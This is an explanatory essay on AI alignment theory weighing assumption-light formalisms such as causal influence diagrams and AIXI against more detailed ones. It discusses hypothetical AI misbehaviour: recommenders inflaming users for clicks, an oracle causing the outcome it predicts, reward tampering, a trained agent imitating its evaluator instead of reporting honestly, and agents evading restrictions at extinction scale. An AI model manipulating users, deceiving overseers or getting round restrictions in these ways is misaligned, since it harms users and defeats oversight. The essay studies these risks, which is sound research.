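# Weak Assumptions and Weak Conclusions in AI Alignment Theory

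## What a formalism assumes and what it can conclude

AI alignment is the technical problem of getting AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, to do what their designers and users want. Much of the work consists of experiments on existing models. Alignment theory is the part that uses definitions and proofs. It produces formalisms, which are sets of definitions and assumptions precise enough to derive conclusions from. A formalism might contain definitions of an agent and of an incentive to manipulate someone, and a theorem about when an agent has that incentive.

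The AI systems that most worry theorists do not exist yet, so theorists must decide how much to assume about how those systems will work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes the architecture of human-level systems as "more concrete than ever (but not certain)" and lists a change of paradigm among the routes to further progress. Some theorists assume very little. Their assumption-light formalisms leave the internals, goals or training of AI systems open, and so apply to many possible systems. Defenders think this lets results outlast changes in technology, while critics think it leaves the results with too little content to be useful.

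### Tools for analysis and designs for agents

People use formalisms as analysis tools and as agent designs. An analysis tool describes or diagnoses systems that others build. An agent design specifies how a system should choose its actions, and its author offers it as something to build or approximate.

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the agent's utility. Analysts use it to identify the agent's incentives. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one for an algorithm that recommends posts to a user in order to collect clicks. One arrow runs from the posts to the user's opinions and another from those opinions to clicks, so the algorithm may be able to earn clicks by changing what the user thinks. The analyst can see this without examining the algorithm's internals.

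AIXI is an agent design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It starts with every computable hypothesis about how its environment produces observations and rewards, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It updates those weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Genewein and colleagues specify that this is optimal only on average. No agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler ones get more weight, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Researchers have since programmed approximations, but Genewein and colleagues compare the gap between AIXI and practice to the gap between thermodynamics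 and instructions for building an engine.

Which job a formalism has affects how risky its assumptions are. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, put the difference in terms of quantifiers. A builder needs a theory under which there exists at least one advanced system whose behaviour people understand. Someone who wants to predict arbitrary systems needs that understanding for all of them, including those that other people made by methods nobody understands. A builder can also make an assumption about internals true, simply by building the thing that way, where an analyst has to guess. (The builder's worry is that somebody else finishes first, using another method.)

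### Policies, rewards and utilities

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) formally defines it as a function from the history so far to the next action. A reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and a training algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) lists what the designer of such a system supplies: an environment, a reward function and a training algorithm. The reward function and the training algorithm are separate choices.

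A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, and an outcome can be a whole history of states and actions. The simplest way to get one is to add up rewards over time:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here ξ is the history, and *R* gives the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at time *t*. Not every utility function can be split into rewards for individual steps like this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) mentions the wish to keep a promise, which a reward for the present state can't account for unless the state includes a record of the promise.

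An expected-utility maximiser picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. Offered a choice between a sure utility of 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0, it takes the gamble, which is worth 5 on average. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives theorists a reason to model advanced AI this way. They proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if it can rank any two gambles, its rankings never run in a circle and vary smoothly with the probabilities, and mixing the same third gamble into two others does not change which of the two it prefers. The theorem does not require the agent to contain a utility function.

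The last term is proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they want. For example, a school might optimise exam results in place of learning. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

### Fewer assumptions, fewer conclusions

The whole dispute rests on a simple logical fact. Suppose A and B are two sets of assumptions and A entails B, meaning that B is true whenever A is true. Two things follow.

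- P(A) ≤ P(B). Every way for A to be true is also a way for B to be true, so B is at least as probable.
- Everything that B proves, A proves too. Starting from A, one derives B and then repeats B's proof.

When a theorist drops an assumption, the remaining assumptions are at least as likely to be true, but they support the same conclusions or fewer. Rice and Manheim apply the point about probability to entire research plans, arguing that a plan that needs many things to be true is weaker than one that needs few. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a simpler story it contains, and a vivid forecast of future AI can seem more probable than it is for the same reason.

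At one extreme, a theorist who assumes nothing is certain to be right but can prove only tautologies, which rule nothing out. At the other extreme, a full blueprint of one machine would settle many questions about that machine, but nobody is going to guess the blueprint correctly.

Dropping an assumption that a proof never used does not weaken the conclusion. A conclusion can also be true when an assumption is false, so the probability that all the assumptions hold is only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. The forum essay *why theorems a brief defence* gives the example of a proof that a piece of software is corrigible (it lets its operators correct it or switch it off) in a world that runs on Newtonian physics. Our world does not, but the proof could still be strong evidence about the software. The essay rightly adds that this depends on the details, since the proof contains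 no estimate of how much goes wrong when its premises are false.

### Three descriptions of one future system

Suppose a theorist wants to derive something about the most capable AI system of the 2030s and is choosing among three descriptions of it. The probabilities only illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

| Description of the system | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Selected by a measured score | 0.95 |
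| Trained by gradient descent on that score | 0.7 |
| A language model trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | 0.4 |

Each row implies the one above it. Gradient descent is one way of selecting by a score, because it adjusts a system's internal numbers step by step in the direction that improves the score. Reinforcement learning, as developers now use it for language models, is one way of doing gradient descent, with the reward model's output as the score.

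Assuming only selection by a score, plus a modest assumption about the score's errors, supports a weak conclusion. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the score as the true goal plus random error. If the error averages zero and is independent of the goal, and only systems scoring above some threshold are kept, their scores will overstate their true value on average, because positive errors help systems pass the threshold. This argument applies to neural networks, evolved programs and job applicants, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is or whether it is dangerous. A system that scores 90 when its true value is 85 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe for that reason alone.

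A formalism that assumes gradient descent takes into account the path by which training produced the system. The result depends on where training began and which situations came up along the way. This permits what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call mechanistic analysis, which is reasoning from a class of training processes to the likely properties of the systems they produce. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but which learned to seek the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. From selection alone, one could conclude that some odd habit might survive, while knowledge of the training process suggests looking for it among habits that helped the score at some stage.

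Theorists know a good deal about a language model's starting point and how it is scored. The network has already learned from an enormous amount of human text. The score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons made by people, or by another AI, to predict which answers they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this method to the economists' theory of revealed preference, which holds that one can infer what people value from how they behave. A theorist can now ask where that inference fails. For instance, raters who cannot check a proof may favour the answer that sounds confident, and the reward model will learn to score it higher.

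Some of the conclusions at this level are reassuring. Thorstad argues that language models understand enough morality to avoid the crudest misreadings of a goal. He told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because an answer in a chat doesn't show how the model would act, but nobody could state the argument while assuming only a score and gradient descent.

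The table gives a probability of 0.95 that a score selected the system and 0.4 that the language-model description is true, so the chance that only the first holds is 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55. In that case, results derived from the language-model description lose their support, while the result about lucky errors keeps its support. But if the future system does turn out to be such a language model, a theorist who assumed only that a score selected it will have missed most of what there was to know. Genewein and colleagues give reasons both to raise and to lower the 0.4. They find some theoretical support for the idea that pretraining and fine-tuning can go a long way towards general intelligence, but they cannot rule out that fundamental shortcomings will show up soon.

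### Four things to assume little about

Those three descriptions differ mainly in how developers produce the system. Formalisms also differ in what they assume about a system's internals, goals, competence and environment, and a formalism can assume little about one of these and a great deal about another.

A system's internals are whatever inside it produces its behaviour. A causal influence diagram represents a decision as a node but doesn't describe the process that produces it. AIXI specifies that process as a particular calculation. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call AIXI a "dualistic" agent, meaning that it stands outside its environment, has to be larger than it, and interacts with it only through fixed channels. A real machine, by contrast, is a small part of the world it reasons about.

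AIXI assumes little about goals, since it accepts any computable reward function. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, is also an attempt to reach conclusions about behaviour without knowing the agent's goals. But assumptions about goals can be too weak. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if any utility function is allowed, even an "agent" that does nothing is a utility maximiser, because one can assign a utility of 1 to exactly what it did and 0 to everything else. Theorists usually have to restrict the utility functions to get stronger results.

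Formalisms that otherwise seem to assume little often contain strong, easily missed assumptions about competence, meaning how well the system pursues its goals. Everitt and colleagues don't need to know anything about an agent's internals, but they define incentives in terms of optimal policies, the ones that achieve the highest possible expected utility. Trained networks can fall well short of that. According to work that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, for a large class of utility functions, an agent cannot feasibly compute choices that satisfy the rationality axioms.

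AIXI seems to assume almost nothing about its environment except that it is computable, and the environment's rules can even change over time. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents like AIXI typically work well only on the condition that the true environment is among their hypotheses. This condition fails if the environment contains a second AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's behavior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that any analysis that relies on this condition no longer applies in that case.

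It helps to ask which subjects a given formalism makes few assumptions about. AIXI and causal influence diagrams do not entail one another, so the rule about entailment cannot rank them by how much they assume. Asking about subjects also helps in repairing arguments that assume too little. Thorstad thinks that arguments for power-seeking AI rely on too few assumptions, and suggests that they may need more about architecture, motivations, learning capacities and training environments. A theorist could add these one at a time and see which conclusions each one supports.

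Durability here means how well a formalism keeps applying, and keeps producing results, as AI technology changes. A formalism that assumes less is more likely to still apply. But reducing risk requires conclusions definite enough to change what people build or permit, and assuming less never yields more of those conclusions. Does durability therefore conflict with usefulness for reducing risk?

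## The case for committing to little about future AI

Defenders of assumption-light formalisms point out that nobody knows how the most dangerous AI systems will work. Theorists can take years to turn a vague worry into a theorem, and by then developers may have moved to another architecture. A theorem about the old architecture is still true but no longer describes the systems that people worry about. A concept that holds for many kinds of system carries less of this risk. Theorists can develop it before the systems exist and reuse it for each new one.

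In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) use chess as an example. A human player and a chess program both often have an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. A spectator can predict that they will try to do so without knowing how either chooses moves, as long as both play well enough. Carey and colleagues therefore describe incentive analysis as "independent of the agent's architecture", and say it lets people assess a whole training regime at once instead of one trained model at a time.

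Defenders also expect only simple ideas to carry over to real AI systems. Rice and Manheim quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote in 2016 that techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have "very simple cores". He contrasted the simple core idea of a causal model with the difficult results that the computer scientist Judea Pearl later proved about causal models. Yudkowsky thought that complicated details would not carry over, and that most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for other people to see that they are open.

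Durable results can be less useful than detailed ones. Under the previous section's illustrative probabilities, a result that needs only selection by a score is 0.95/0.4 ≈ 2.4 times as likely to apply as a detailed result about language models trained by reinforcement learning. It is the better bet if, when it applies, it is at least 42% as useful as the detailed result is when that one applies. If it is only a tenth as useful, the detailed result is the better bet. The case for durable results also weakens if today's architecture lasts.

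### Reducing confusion before there is a design

Some of the concepts that theorists would like to reuse do not yet exist in a satisfactory form. MIRI tried to develop them through its research agenda on "highly reliable agent designs". Its researchers studied cases where the standard models of an agent break down, such as when an agent has to reason about itself as one more physical object in the world. Rice and Manheim interviewed experts and collected the arguments for this work. The most modest argument is that the work produces something useful for AI safety. The most ambitious are that it will yield a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from scratch, or to predict any agent at all. An intermediate argument is that it helps with deconfusion, MIRI's word for replacing muddled concepts with ones that people can reason about coherently.

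Supporters of this approach point out that people were once deeply confused about infinity, electromagnetism and where animals came from, and later found coherent ways to think about them. MIRI's researchers hoped to do the same for agency, counterfactuals (what would have happened if an agent had acted differently) and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows). This could help even without producing a precise theory, because people who are less confused about agents can more easily notice a safety problem, explain it and judge whether a proposed fix addresses it. Nate Soares of MIRI expected a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning to help with deception, unstable goals and probably failures that nobody had thought of. Theorists can therefore prepare for future failures without knowing what they will be or what architecture the AI will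 have.

Supporters go further and claim that aligning advanced AI is hopeless while people remain this confused. Yudkowsky compared it to flying a rocket to the Moon without having invented calculus. But people fired rockets for centuries before Newton and improved them by trial and error. Theory became indispensable for reaching the Moon because engineers could not make hundreds of failed attempts. The comparison supports the claim only if developers will get very few attempts at aligning advanced AI. The historical examples are also all confusions that people eventually resolved. Philosophers have argued about free will for over two thousand years without settling it, and agency could turn out to be more like free will than like electromagnetism.

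Critics have other objections. According to Rice and Manheim, Richard Ngo replied that safety research on machine learning, or even cognitive psychology, might reduce the same confusion. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls the agenda in *Embedded Agency* "highly speculative" because it makes progress on risk depend on breakthroughs in old puzzles about self-reference. The paper instead proposes a provable safety layer with an input that lets operators force the agent to switch itself off. Rohin Shah doubts that anyone can build on imprecise theories, an objection the next section discusses.

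Wei Dai was concerned that a reusable concept, one that helps people align many kinds of AI, might also help them build more capable AI. He gave this as a reason for stopping his work on decision theory.

These objections are strongest against the claim that deconfusion deserves priority over everything else. Rice and Manheim note that this claim also requires safety research on machine learning to be unlikely to succeed. The smaller claim, that clearer concepts have some value before any design exists, assumes much less. Only Dai's objection directly challenges it, because he thought the work might do net harm.

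### Causal influence diagrams

Causal influence diagrams are a good place to examine the durability argument, because they have exact definitions and several years of published work behind them. Analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues turned them around and used them to predict what machine learning systems will do. The diagrams have three types of node:

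- A decision node is a choice that the agent makes.
- A chance node is a feature of the environment that the agent does not choose directly.
- A utility node is a quantity that the agent optimises. If there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum.

An arrow means that one variable directly influences another. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

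In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) distinguish a graph from a model. The graph contains only nodes and arrows. A model adds parameters, which are the values each variable can take and the probability of each value given the variables that point to it. The agent's policy supplies the probabilities for the decision. Many models can fit the same graph.

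In the recommender example, the decision node is the choice of posts and the utility node is clicks. The chance nodes are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. The original opinions influence the system's model, which informs the choice of posts. The posts and the original opinions influence the later opinions, and the posts and the later opinions influence clicks.

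An instrumental control incentive exists when the agent's influence on some variable makes a difference to its utility. Formally, there is such an incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is an alternative decision *d* for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

Here **pa**ᴰ is what the agent observes before it chooses, and *U* is its total utility. *U* with the subscript *X*_d is the utility the agent would get if *X* took the value that decision *d* would have given it, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. For the recommender, the question is whether the number of clicks would change if the user saw one set of posts but their opinions changed as if they had seen another.

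Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node, so an analyst can check for this incentive by looking at the graph. The recommender's graph has a path from posts through later opinions to clicks, so it admits an incentive to control those opinions. It admits no incentive to control the user's original opinions, because no path leads from the posts to them.

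### What the path test establishes

The test is much more informative when there is no path. In that case, either the decision cannot affect *X* or *X* cannot affect utility. Changing *X* to what it would have been under another decision then leaves utility unchanged, so there is no incentive in any model that fits the graph.

When there is a path, Carey and colleagues prove only that at least one model with that graph has the incentive. They construct one in which every variable along the path copies the variable before it, and everything else is zero. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but the utility would have been 0 if *X* had behaved as though the agent had chosen 0. A given system with the same graph may or may not have the incentive.

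Three invented recommenders share the graph above. In all of them, calm posts leave the user calm and inflammatory posts make the user angry. The numbers are clicks per hundred posts.

| Posts and user | Recommender A | Recommender B | Recommender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts, calm user | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Calm posts, angry user | 45 | 30 | 31 |
| Inflammatory posts, calm user | 20 | 20 | 20 |
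| Inflammatory posts, angry user | 50 | 20 | 21 |

Recommender A does best by showing inflammatory posts, which get 50 clicks. The same posts would get only 20 if they left the user calm, so A has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. All of its gain from inflammatory posts comes from making the user angry.

In recommender B, the user's mood has no effect on clicks and there is no incentive.

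Recommender C earns 30 clicks by showing calm posts and 21 by showing inflammatory ones, so its best choice is calm posts. Calm posts would earn 31 clicks if the user were somehow angry, so the two sides of the definition differ and the incentive exists. But an optimal C still leaves its user calm. Knowing that a particular system has the incentive is therefore not enough to conclude that it will manipulate anyone.

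The path test gives the same answer for all three. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot be used to compare the strength of incentives, and they see the reliance on structure as both a strength and a weakness. An analyst can use the test before anyone has measured clicks, often while designers can still choose what to build.

Everitt and his co-authors suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, an idea that other researchers later developed into training methods. In the causal graph, no path from the recommender's choices to its reward then runs through the user's later opinions, so the incentive to control them disappears whatever the parameters. This holds only if the graph is right. If the prediction model learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, it could reward the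 recommender for those changes. To avoid this, they propose training the prediction model on posts that users see individually.

Even with the incentive removed, the recommender could still change people's opinions as a side effect of showing them what they like. Carey and colleagues also warn that one variable can act as a proxy for another. If anger is correlated with another variable that the recommender still has an incentive to control, the recommender may end up choosing the same inflammatory posts.

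The same test works on very different systems, such as an AI that answers questions and earns a reward when its answers turn out to be correct. Everitt and colleagues analysed this case in 2019 with an earlier test, which looked for a path from the variable to utility without asking whether the decision could affect the variable. If the AI predicts a company's bankruptcy, investors who believe it may sell their shares and cause the bankruptcy, which earns the AI its reward. The path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy, in which the operators toss a biased coin after each question. On heads, they read the answer and give no reward. On tails, nobody reads it, and they reward the AI if it later proves correct. The diagram makes it easy to see why the AI can then never earn a reward by influencing the world through its readers.

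### The record from 2019 to 2026

The framework changed a good deal in its first two years. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues said that an agent had an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it could gain utility by setting that variable at will. A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that this overstated the incentives that shape behaviour, because a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of bringing it about. Their own definition counted only the influence an agent actually has, and the 2021 paper developed it into the instrumental control incentive. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) pointed out that the existing results covered one agent making one decision, and offered causal games, which are diagrams with several agents, as a basis for extending them.

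In 2026 people were still citing the framework and proving new results with it, and they had applied it to new kinds of systems.

Citation is the weakest evidence of value. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper about long-lived personal AI agents, cites the 2021 work as a "descriptive" analysis of the incentives a system already has. It then turns to a different task, installing incentives in a running system and measuring whether the system's behaviour changes. The diagrams are background for this project, but the citation does not show that they contributed to it.

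New applications count for more. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists uses of the diagrams and their extensions in work on reward tampering (where an AI modifies its own reward function), discrimination by classifiers and political polarisation by recommenders. Researchers have also used them to define what it means for an AI system to be honest, deceptive or manipulative, which is quite different from the fitness tracker and video game examples in the 2019 paper.

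Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extended causal games to groups that behave like a single agent. One example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic's objective is to predict reward accurately, and the actor's is to get high predictions from the critic. Neither part maximises the reward itself, yet the whole system seems to pursue it. Earlier researchers had drawn such a system as both two agents and one, without explaining what justified the simpler diagram. The paper explains this by giving conditions under which a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. It also uses the method to measure how far different voting rules turn a group of voters into a collective agent.

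The most substantial new result concerns the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's verdicts. Suppose every verdict in training is right. The AI could learn to report whether code is correct, or it could learn to report what the engineer would say. Both policies get perfect scores in training, but they later give different reports on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

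The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and that its guesses are always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. It also assumes that the training method does not favour one agent over another if both perform optimally in training. Such a method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every sufficiently capable agent will imitate the evaluator.

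Like the path test, the theorem's "may" is weak because it gives no probability of getting the dishonest agent. But the theorem still implies that no training method of this type can guarantee honesty. Its assumptions are not all weak, since Friedl and colleagues require an agent that acts optimally under every change in its environment and assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They say that they offer no solution.

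This work also provides a concrete example for the deconfusion argument. The original informal statement of the problem, from 2021, did not specify whether "latent" meant hidden from the AI or hidden from the people asking the questions. Friedl and colleagues had to decide, and they found that in all the difficult cases, the fact was hidden from the people. They also had to separate honesty from truthfulness. An AI that believes a false weather report and repeats it is honest but not truthful, so rewarding true answers is not quite the same as rewarding honest ones.

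### Does survival show merit?

It is easy to find a formalism that has lasted until 2026, so a fair test of whether assuming little helps formalisms last must also count the failures. Suppose that theorists proposed twenty assumption-light formalisms in 2019 and twenty tied to the architectures of the day, and that two of each are still in use. One could write an impressive history of either pair of survivors, but the survival rates would be the same, so assuming little would have made no difference to survival.

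MIRI's work also assumed little about how future AI would be built, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI had moved away from it, having become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. No new architecture had refuted the work, and its concepts still applied to as many systems as before. To be durable in the full sense, a formalism must continue to apply and its supporters must continue to expect useful results from it.

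The continued use of causal influence diagrams is also less surprising than it looks. They can represent any system that makes choices and receives a score, so it was almost certain in 2019 that people could diagram whatever came next. Continued results are better evidence, though they came partly because the same people kept working. Tom Everitt is an author of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 papers and of the 2026 impossibility theorem, and Lewis Hammond worked on causal games before applying them to collective agents. Results from people with no earlier connection to the framework would be more persuasive.

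A more serious worry is that some ideas last because no evidence could count against them. Astrology has lasted longer than many theories that made definite predictions. An idea's survival is evidence of its merit only to the extent that people would have abandoned it if it were useless, and they might keep a useless idea if it is vague enough.

Defenders can reply that people have found and corrected errors in this framework, which they could not have done if its ideas were vague. Carey and colleagues replaced a definition that their own collaborators had published a year earlier. Everitt and colleagues refuted a 1999 criterion for deciding which observations are useful to an agent. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The high school helps the prediction, but the criterion, taken literally, classes it as useless.

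The concept of an agent is vague, since anything counts as an agent if theorists allow any utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rest of the game. This requirement is weak, but it excludes objects such as rocks, which behave the same way in every setting.

These replies show that the mathematics is precise, but not that the diagrams predict how AI systems behave. To test the predictions, researchers could train one recommender on real clicks and another on predicted clicks, and compare the effects on users. If the one trained on predicted clicks learned to inflame people because doing so raised its score, a defender could say that the graph must have lacked an arrow, and by the logic of the theorem that would be correct. But an analyst who adds the arrow only after seeing the failure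 has not predicted it.

The defence is strongest where designers can check the graph in advance. Everitt and colleagues observe that many causal relationships follow directly from how people design an agent and its objective. The developers of a recommender know which numbers go into its reward, because they wrote the code that computes it. But they would have to study users to find out whether a month of inflammatory posts changes what those users believe.

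## The case that modest assumptions yield too little

Critics of formalisms with weak assumptions can accept that the mathematics is correct and will outlast every current AI system, but they object that it is too uninformative. Some well-known claims are true but rule nothing out. Others describe a danger without specifying how much optimisation would cause it. Some critics also doubt that any theory of agents will be precise enough for engineers to build on.

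### Every behaviour maximises something

An agent that does nothing still counts as a utility maximiser if theorists allow any utility function. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed that the same is true of every behaviour, as long as the utility function may rank whole histories. The assumption that an advanced AI will maximise expected utility then excludes nothing. Take any policy π that picks a definite action in each situation, and define a utility function over histories *h*:

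$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ would have chosen every action in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, however its environment responds. No policy can get more than 1, so π maximises expected utility.

A chess program that resigns on its first move in every game perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it resigns at once and 0 to all others. Spectators expect a good player to try to capture its opponent's queen because they know that the player wants to win. They couldn't predict this if they knew only that the player maximises some utility function over histories.

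The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not solve this problem, because theorists can choose what counts as an outcome. Suppose an agent owns painting A and ten coins. It pays one coin to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It ends up with A and seven coins. If outcomes are final possessions, and the agent prefers more coins to fewer, no utility function fits this behaviour. If outcomes are histories, a utility function can fit it, because the agent may like swapping paintings.

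Restricting the utility function can restore much of the lost content. Suppose an agent presses a left or a right button ten times. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences maximises some utility function over histories. Now assume that each press earns a reward that depends only on the button pressed, and that the two buttons give different rewards. Only pressing left every time or right every time can maximise the total reward. An observer who sees a maximiser press left once can therefore predict the other nine presses.

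Defenders can fairly reply that nobody had functions like *U*_π in mind. Such a function can only be written down once the policy is known, so it describes behaviour without explaining it. Theorists who worry about utility maximisers usually imagine a fairly simple goal about the state of the world, such as owning as many coins as possible. That is a substantive assumption that could be false, so theorists need evidence that training produces goals of this kind, which the theorem about rational preferences does not provide.

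### Every policy is Pareto optimal

One of the early arguments for AIXI had a similar weakness. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much expected reward in every environment in a given class and strictly more in at least one. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments.

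The proof is short for policies that do not randomise. Suppose a policy σ improves on π in the sense just defined. Then the two must choose different actions after some finite history. We can build an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes π's action next, and 0 at every later step otherwise. (Later rewards count for less, which keeps the totals finite.) π earns more than σ in this environment, so σ does not do at least as well everywhere. The environment is computable because its program only has to store a finite history and one action.

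The chess program that always resigns is therefore Pareto optimal too. Some computable environment pays a fortune for resigning.

AIXI still has the highest average reward when simpler environments get more weight. But simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of language make AIXI behave very badly. The case for AIXI therefore depends on an assumption about which environments are likely, even though AIXI considers every computable environment.

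### How much optimisation is dangerous?

Other claims about AI do rule out some possibilities but leave out the number that matters most. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) discuss a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. In its weak version, almost any goal that people specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. The word "almost" leaves room for trivial goals, such as shutting down immediately, and for a perfect specification of human values.

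It is easy to confuse the weak version with a stronger, uniform one. Let *D*(*G*, *O*) mean that humanity goes extinct if an AI pursues goal *G* with at least *O* units of optimisation power, whatever the right units are. Leaving the exceptions aside, the two versions are:

- **Weak:** ∀*G* ∃*O* *D*(*G*, *O*). For every goal, there is a dangerous amount of optimisation.
- **Uniform:** ∃*O* ∀*G* *D*(*G*, *O*). There is an amount of optimisation that is dangerous for every goal.

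For example, every bridge has some load that would break it, but it is a stronger claim that a single load would break every bridge. The stronger claim follows if there are finitely many bridges, because the load that breaks the strongest would break them all. If there were infinitely many bridges, with no limit to their strength, no single load would break them all.

Every bridge has a breaking load, and people cross bridges every day. A lorry driver learns very little from either claim. The driver needs to know the weight of the lorry and the strength of the next bridge.

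The weak version could likewise be true in a world where AI poses no real danger of extinction. The dangerous amount of optimisation might be out of reach. People might choose goals that do not call for unlimited optimisation, such as following a rule, or correct each goal before an AI pursues it far enough to do serious harm. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that the law implies actual extinction only if arbitrarily powerful optimisation is possible.

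A quantitative version would relate a goal, and the amount of optimisation behind it, to how good or bad the result is. At least three thresholds matter for a given goal: the point past which more optimisation makes things worse, the point past which people would have been better off without any, and the point at which they go extinct. If these are at 10, 20 and 1,000 units, people would probably notice that things were getting worse, stop, and specify the goal more carefully. If they are at 10, 20 and 21, people might have no time to react. The weak version holds in both cases, but a policymaker should respond to them very differently.

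### What an informative model would have to contain

Theorists might hope to find such numbers by building a formal model and solving it. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need to contain to be informative about extinction, and they begin with a story in which Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points directly at the Moon and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there.

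To check this argument, Alice and Bob need a model with directions, a Moon that moves, and a travel time, but it doesn't have to be an accurate model of spaceflight. They couldn't use a model with a stationary Moon to check whether Bob is right. These three features are necessary but may not be enough. Kovarik and colleagues note that a model with a moving Moon can still be uninformative because it leaves out the Moon's diameter.

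A crude model can do a lot once it has the right features. The Moon moves at about 1 kilometre per second and has a radius of about 1,700 kilometres, so a rocket that flies straight at the Moon's starting position must arrive within about half an hour, or the Moon will have moved out of the way. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so the rocket would have to travel at more than 200 kilometres per second. The Apollo astronauts took about three days to get there. This model is badly inaccurate because it ignores gravity, but it is good enough to support Bob's argument.

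Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to an argument for the weak version of the law. For each step, they identify a feature that a model must have before anyone can use it to evaluate that step.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A model without it |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values exactly, because concepts such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. | Human concepts are not basic building blocks of the model. | An agent has two actions, labelled "help" and "harm". |
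| A wrongly specified goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource. | The agent can change or dismantle almost anything. | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue, is full of inert objects. |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and their environment. | Some outcomes represent human extinction. | In a boat-racing game, the worst outcome is a crash. |
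| Restrictions on a powerful agent will fail, because the world offers many ways around them. | The model contains at least one such way. | Someone builds a copy of the Earth inside the game *Minecraft*. |

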